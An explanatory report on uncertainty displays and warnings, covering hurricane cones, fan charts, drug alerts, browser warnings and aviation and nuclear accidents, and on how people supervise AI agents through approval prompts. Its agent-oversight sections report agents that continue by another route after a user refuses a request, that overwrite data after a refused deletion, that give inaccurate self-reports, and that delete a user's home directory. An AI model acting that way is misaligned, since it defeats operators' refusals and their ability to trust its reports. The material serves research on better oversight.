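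In the zones most exposed to flooding, 53% of people evacuated around Tampa Bay and 31% on the coast further south. About half of those who stayed in the south told a government survey that they would have left if Charley had seemed likely to hit them directly. This fits the view that people watched the line and ignored the cone, but the two areas may also have differed in evacuation orders, housing and experience of storms. Broad and colleagues do not claim that the graphic caused people to stay.

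The weather service later asked the public to choose between the original map, one without the line and one with only circles. Of the 962 people who replied, 540 preferred the original and 121 preferred the version without the line. One person objected to removing the line because they would connect the dots in their head anyway. The respondents chose to take part and many already followed the centre's forecasts, so the vote is weak evidence of what would help other people.

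### What people think the cone means

Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic*. About 44% wrongly thought the map showed the storm's size, and 48% thought the cone showed every possible path of its centre. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly.

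These were true-or-false questions, so someone who guessed every answer would have a 6% chance of getting all four right. An error rate of 48% could mean that about half of people hold the wrong belief, or that nearly everyone is guessing. Some answers suggest confusion about the survey itself, such as the 29% who said a hurricane warning was the notice that worried them least. The survey shows that many people do not understand the cone, but it is less reliable evidence of what they believe instead.

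In an experiment reported in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017), 179 students saw a hurricane forecast drawn as either a cone or a set of lines representing possible tracks. Afterwards, 70% of those who saw the cone wrongly said it showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the lines. The cone group also predicted a larger and stronger storm at the centre of the forecast path.

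The lines also led some students to overestimate the risk to places directly under them. In a second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. They chose the rig farther from the middle of the forecast in only 12 of 688 trials when the nearer rig was on a line, but in 304 of 688 when the farther rig was on a line. The lines were only a sample of possible tracks, so a rig between two lines was not safer than one under a line.

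Not all studies find serious confusion. *Hurricane knowledge and interpretation of forecasted error cone and wind potential graphics* reports that participants understood the cone well. The track line changed their perceived risk from damaging winds, but the cone did not. This supports the concern about the line more than the concern about the cone.

### The cone in 2026

According to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*, the standard map now shows storm watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast. It also uses one shade for all five days, where earlier maps had a dotted area for the last two. In the survey by Evans and colleagues, 58% of people wrongly thought the dotted area showed the storm at its largest.

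Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a test of the inland version with people in Florida and Georgia. This version helped them find areas under a watch but not areas under a warning, the more urgent notice. It did not change their sense of risk or their plans to protect themselves.

The Atlantic cone also became about 4% to 8% narrower at most ranges in 2026, because recent forecasts had been more accurate. The narrower cone could mislead people who treat its edge as the limit of the danger. A town just inside the 2025 cone could be outside the 2026 cone for an identical storm.

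The centre also tested a second cone during the 2026 season, described in the National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*. It replaces the circles with ellipses, which treat errors in the storm's speed and direction separately. Each ellipse should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. Someone who mistakes the edge of an ellipse for a hard limit would then be wrong about one time in ten, instead of one in three.

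Forecasters need to check the 90% figure against the two errors together. If each axis covered 90% of its own kind of error, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published fan charts of inflation since 1996. Shaded bands spread out from the latest data, and the actual figure should fall within the fan 90% of the time.

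How well the Bank of England's fan charts have represented uncertainty depends on the period and on what the Bank was forecasting. Kenneth Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, found that the early charts overstated the uncertainty a year ahead. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation charts relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so. Some statistical models did better than the fan charts, especially for extreme outcomes.

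Good average calibration did not prevent a large failure. In November 2021, the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the fan. A 90% band should miss about 10 times in 100 quarters, but the misses can cluster. A fan could miss every quarter for two and a half years, leaving its users with no useful guide to the uncertainty during that time, and still have 90% coverage over 25 years.

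The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that other central banks' forecasts had worsened to a similar degree, so the Bank's errors were probably unavoidable. He still recommended dropping the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and received little public attention. He suggested publishing alternative scenarios and the record of past errors.

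The Bank has followed only part of this advice. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) write that the Bank will keep the charts "for now" but base them only on past forecast errors. Policymakers used to adjust the fans to reflect their own view of the risks, which they now describe in words.

This makes it clearer what the fan represents. It also gives the fan the same weakness as the hurricane cone, because a new source of uncertainty does not widen it until forecasts have gone wrong. The words could describe that uncertainty earlier, but readers may interpret them differently, as they do the IPCC's probability terms.

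In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Taylor called this decision unusual in the speech *Central reservations*. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when a single scenario replaced the central forecast and its fan chart. Scenarios can show how events might unfold, but a reader cannot compare them with a decision threshold unless they come with probabilities.

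### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. In the 2006 review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. In the 2003 study *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care*, Weingart and colleagues found that doctors overrode 89% of the alerts about serious drug interactions.

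A doctor can be right to override an alert. The patient may have safely taken the two flagged drugs together for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor the patient with blood tests. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 53%. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, ranging from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. We therefore cannot tell from an override rate alone whether doctors are careless or the alerts are poor.

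Some hospitals have reduced the number of alerts that interrupt doctors. *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Shah et al., 2006) describes a system that interrupted doctors only for the more serious problems. About 71% of its 18,115 alerts appeared without interrupting, and doctors accepted 67% of the rest.

That figure is high compared with the earlier studies, but removing minor alerts raises the acceptance rate even if doctors respond to serious alerts exactly as before. For example, if doctors accept 60 of 100 serious alerts and 40 of 900 minor ones, they accept 10% overall. Removing all the minor alerts would raise the rate to 60%.

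Comparing alerts of similar severity avoids this problem. Paterno and colleagues (2009) did this in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, a study of two hospitals that used the same underlying list of drug interactions. One hospital varied how it displayed alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way.

| Severity of the interaction | Alerts accepted, displayed by severity | Alerts accepted, all displayed alike |
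|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate for the most severe alerts shows only that the software worked, because it did not let doctors continue with those combinations. The result for moderate alerts is more informative because doctors could override them. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and accepting more alerts does not prove that patients were safer.

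It matters to measure the harm from stopping an action as well, because a count of accepted alerts can make a harmful design look like a clear success. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, ran a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from combining a blood thinner with an antibiotic, because the two can cause bleeding when taken together. Clinicians who got this alert dropped the second drug after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

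### Browser warnings

Web browsers interrupt people with a warning when they try to open a dangerous page. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often they continued to the page.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
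| Phishing (a fake page that steals passwords) | 9% | 18% |
| A problem with the encrypted connection | 33% | 70% |

Most people heeded warnings about malware and phishing. They did much better than the testers who blocked 13.6% of an AI agent's dangerous commands, but a full-page warning that names a danger is easier to understand than a line of code.

Many encryption warnings appear because a website's owner has set up the site incorrectly, so continuing past them is often harmless. The difference between 33% and 70% is still large, but design may not explain all of it. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It could also remember a person's choice, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings. The two browsers also had different users.

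Later experiments compared the two browsers' warnings among Chrome users alone. In *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt and colleagues showed some users a copy of the Firefox warning. About 56% continued to the site, compared with 68% of those who saw Chrome's own warning. The appearance and steps of the warning therefore explained about a third of the gap between the browsers' continuation rates.

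In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues then redesigned the warning to make the safe choice prominent and the option to proceed hard to find. The share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but people still did not understand the threat well. A design can therefore change what people do without helping them judge the risk, which is useful only when the safe choice is almost always right.

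### False alarms in air traffic control

Air traffic control software warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) expected controllers to start ignoring these alerts because many are false. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, they examined radar records of 495 alerts from several control centres. About 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

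Controllers at centres with more false alerts responded to fewer alerts overall. But they showed no sign of missing more true alerts or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

Controllers can quickly check whether an alert is right because they already watch the aircraft on radar, an advantage many other operators lack. More than half of the alerts were also true, compared with 1.8% of the first monitor's flags in the earlier calculation. The result suggests that people can tolerate many false alarms if they can check them independently, but it isn't evidence that an operator who sees only an agent's description of its command could do the same.

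People can also respond to false alarms by switching the system off. In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The airport had a system to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but the US aviation authority had disabled it over most of its area because of nuisance alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It listed the disabled warning system as a contributing factor, along with fatigue and inadequate training. Studies of how controllers respond to alerts would miss this kind of failure, because a disabled system produces no alerts.

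### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and stuck open. When a light in the control room went out, the operators concluded the valve had closed. It stayed open for more than two hours, draining cooling water from the reactor, and part of the core melted.

The light was meant to fix a known gap in the display, but it showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open and did not measure the valve's position. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

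The operators also had a high temperature reading from the pipe beyond the valve, which could mean that the valve was open. But valves there had been leaking for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

The commission blamed the display only in part. The operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because another gauge led them to think the system was too full. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the cooling on. It criticised the operators' training and written procedures, and the industry's failure to learn from a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. After about 20 minutes, the operators there realised that a relief valve was open. They closed it, and the core was not damaged.

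A screen for supervising an AI agent can have the same defect as the light. If it shows "backup complete" when the agent has only sent the backup command, the operator may approve a deletion even though no usable backup exists. The screen should show the result of an independent check, such as the size of the backup file and whether a test restore worked.

### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

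Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On each aircraft, a faulty sensor on one side of the nose gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An automatic system called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

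The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side. A message, "AOA DISAGREE", was supposed to appear when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had intended it as a standard feature, but because of a software error it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display of the sensor readings. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the message did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020, but did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

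The missing message probably mattered less to the Lion Air pilots in their last minutes than it might seem. They already faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. One more message would have added to that load without explaining MCAS, which the pilots' manuals did not describe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to MCAS pushing the nose down, but without the other alerts that a failed sensor would trigger.

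The alert might have helped more before the flight. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that because it did not appear, earlier crews could not report it and mechanics could not use it to find the faulty sensor. They listed the missing alert as one of nine contributing factors. The others included MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and a repair shop's incorrect calibration of the sensor.

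When a conflict indicator shows no mark, the software may have found no conflict, or it may never have checked. A screen for the customer database should show when the check last ran and which rules it covered.

### Accidents and the flights that landed

Investigators start with an accident and look for anything that contributed to it. They rarely examine the displays of plants and aircraft that had no trouble, so accident reports cannot show how often a misleading light or a missing alert leads to harm. The reports also cannot show how many accidents a better display would have prevented.

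Near misses provide some of the missing comparison. The Lion Air aircraft had flown the night before with the same faulty sensor and no working disagreement alert. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail's stabiliser and landed safely. The missing alert alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash. But the crew's written report left out the shaking control column and the switch they had used, so the next pilots and the mechanics did not learn how serious the problem had been.

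## What operators report and what rules require

Accident reports and logs can show that an operator approved a dangerous command, but researchers usually have to ask operators to find out why. Most of the people they have asked about AI agents are software developers, who adopted agents early.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who use a coding agent can check the code it writes and the actions it takes, such as running a command. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both kinds of checking in *From Delegation to Action Approval*.

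Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Both figures are high partly because a single kind of action was enough to count. For any one kind, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless action quickly can also be sensible.

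Developers who knew about the dangers of agents reported less careful review. Of the 201 developers who answered the question, 147 knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice such as putting passwords in code. Among these 147, 70% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. The survey cannot show which came first, and some people may have learned about the risks from their own careless approvals. Still, the results give little reason to think that telling operators about past accidents will make them read prompts more carefully.

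Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without a close look. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to look closely at actions before approving them.

### Why people stop reading

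In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others about agents' requests for permission. The 107 who answered the permission questions reported the following about themselves.

| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| They sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning | 42% |
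| They skim requests | 34% |
| They have become less careful over time | 34% |
| They approve by default | 21% |

At least 22% of respondents said they paid close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. Some of them may look only at the part they consider important, since 32% of all respondents checked which file a request named and 25% focused on the command or title. Asking only about attention would have made operators look more careful than asking about reading.

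People stopped following the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, were tired or had too much text to read. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. These answers are compatible because an operator can search a record after something goes wrong, but has to follow a stream of reasoning as it appears.

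Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and version control to make deletions recoverable. Salerno and colleagues therefore propose that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how. They did not ask survey respondents whether they wanted this. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 34 of 175 written answers about what would justify giving agents more freedom mentioned undoing mistakes or limiting the damage. For the customer records, a prompt could show "permanent, no tested backup" or "recoverable for 30 days". The first would be a good reason to stop even if the projected risk were the same in both cases.

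The same interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A Refuse button can mean "do not run this command" or "do not do this by any method". If an operator refuses a deletion and the agent overwrites the records with blanks instead, the customer data is still gone. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between the two meanings.

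### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, who rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, the developers used four shortcuts: they judged the work by the agent's plan, treated passed tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

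The first shortcut fails when an agent departs from its plan. The second fails when the tests do not cover a defect, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The fourth is the hardest to correct with a display, because someone who does not know the programming language may be unable to judge even a clear account of what the agent did. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a language they had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and released the feature.

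Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they may have had little need to watch. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, so they are weak evidence of how people supervise the longer tasks that agents now perform.

### Prompts that did not show the damage

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described security flaws or attack demonstrations. In one case, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

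In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge what the command would do. A prompt to run a program called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. In 80 reports, actions ran without a prompt because the user had approved them all in advance. A better prompt could not have helped by then, although Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because they are frequent and uninformative.

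These complaints are useful because they show what was missing from the screen. Like accident reports, they leave out the prompts that worked, so they cannot show how often prompts mislead people.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. The user reviews the files that changed instead of predicting what a command will do. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using the system noticed and undid it. In the other three, the damage remained in the changes awaiting review, where the user would have to notice it to protect the files.

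### What people want and what helps them

Self-reports are good evidence of people's reasons, wishes and workarounds, but much weaker evidence of how often failures happen. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) compared what 73 experienced users remembered unprompted with their answers about concrete scenarios. The users often failed to recall failures until they saw an example. They also judged the most severe kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice, which suggests that surveys may miss some of the failures that matter most.

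Operators' wish for a display also doesn't show that it would work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56% of respondents wanted finer control over what agents may do. The same paper describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach when asked.

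Experiments on showing people more information have also had mixed results. Seeing recorded effects helped volunteers refuse harmful requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but a redesigned trace did not help Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants find more errors. Wu, Wermke and colleagues therefore treat the benefit of previews as a hypothesis to test, and specify that previews should improve decisions, not only increase confidence.

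### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on such systems. The article does not require any particular display, such as a probability or an uncertainty band.

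As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and controlling safety in transport. An agent that cleans up a customer database would not normally count as high-risk, nor would a coding agent like the one at PocketOS.

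Article 14 does not explicitly require tests with operators. Another article requires companies to test that high-risk systems comply with the law, including the oversight requirements, but it does not explicitly require operators to take part. A company might therefore argue that a confidence figure, a log and a stop button are enough. Technical standards could settle the question, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the only finished standard for high-risk systems dealt with quality management.

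*Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes judging oversight by a more demanding criterion, whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The paper warns that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Even people who have the means may not use them. Anthropic's 1,053 testers could refuse the dangerous command, but most approved it.

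### Voluntary advice for agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a voluntary document, gives more specific advice on agents. It recommends that developers combine a summary of the agent's plan, a record of the tools it used and signs of whether it followed the rules into one understandable account of each stage. The organisation using the agent should decide which important decisions the screen flags as they happen. Operators should be able to pause, redirect or stop the agent and reverse its actions, using controls it cannot tamper with. Monitoring should not depend on the agent's own reports, which is sound advice because those reports are often wrong.

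The document also advises relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but its guidance on human oversight does not recommend testing whether operators catch the remaining errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the better an automated system works, the less practice people get at handling its failures. An agent's good record is therefore a reason to ask for fewer approvals, but it does not show that operators will handle the remaining ones well.

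### Aircraft alerts and nuclear control rooms

Aviation rules specify much more exactly what an alert must do. The US regulation on flight crew alerting in airliners, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to help the crew identify a problem and decide what to do. Crews must be able to notice and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear together. Warnings, which call for an immediate response, must be red. Cautions, which call for immediate awareness and a later response, must be amber or yellow. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The design must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

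A light that works and is the right colour still fails this rule if crews cannot understand it. The Federal Aviation Administration recommends in its guidance that pilots with varied backgrounds evaluate the alerts. But the agency allowed Boeing to certify the 737 MAX without meeting parts of the regulation, because the aircraft was modified from an older design.

After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators required nuclear control rooms to show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, which the plant's original indicator light did not do. A company can meet this requirement by installing the right indicator, without testing whether operators would notice it during an emergency.

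The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance document NUREG-0700 covers the design of displays and alarms, including how to prioritize alarms and reduce unnecessary ones. NUREG-0711 covers the whole control room design process and calls for a final test in which operating crews handle normal operations and accidents in a simulator. The designers decide in advance what counts as a pass. Neither document is legally binding, but the commission's staff use them to review applications.

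A company could test its deletion screen in the same way, with its own operators and a copy of the database. It would mix dangerous deletions with harmless ones and set a pass mark for each kind, so that operators could not pass by refusing everything. The test would need to be fairly large. If operators stopped all of 10 dangerous deletions, their true success rate could still be as low as 75%. To show with 95% confidence that operators stop at least 90%, the company would need them to stop 29 out of 29.
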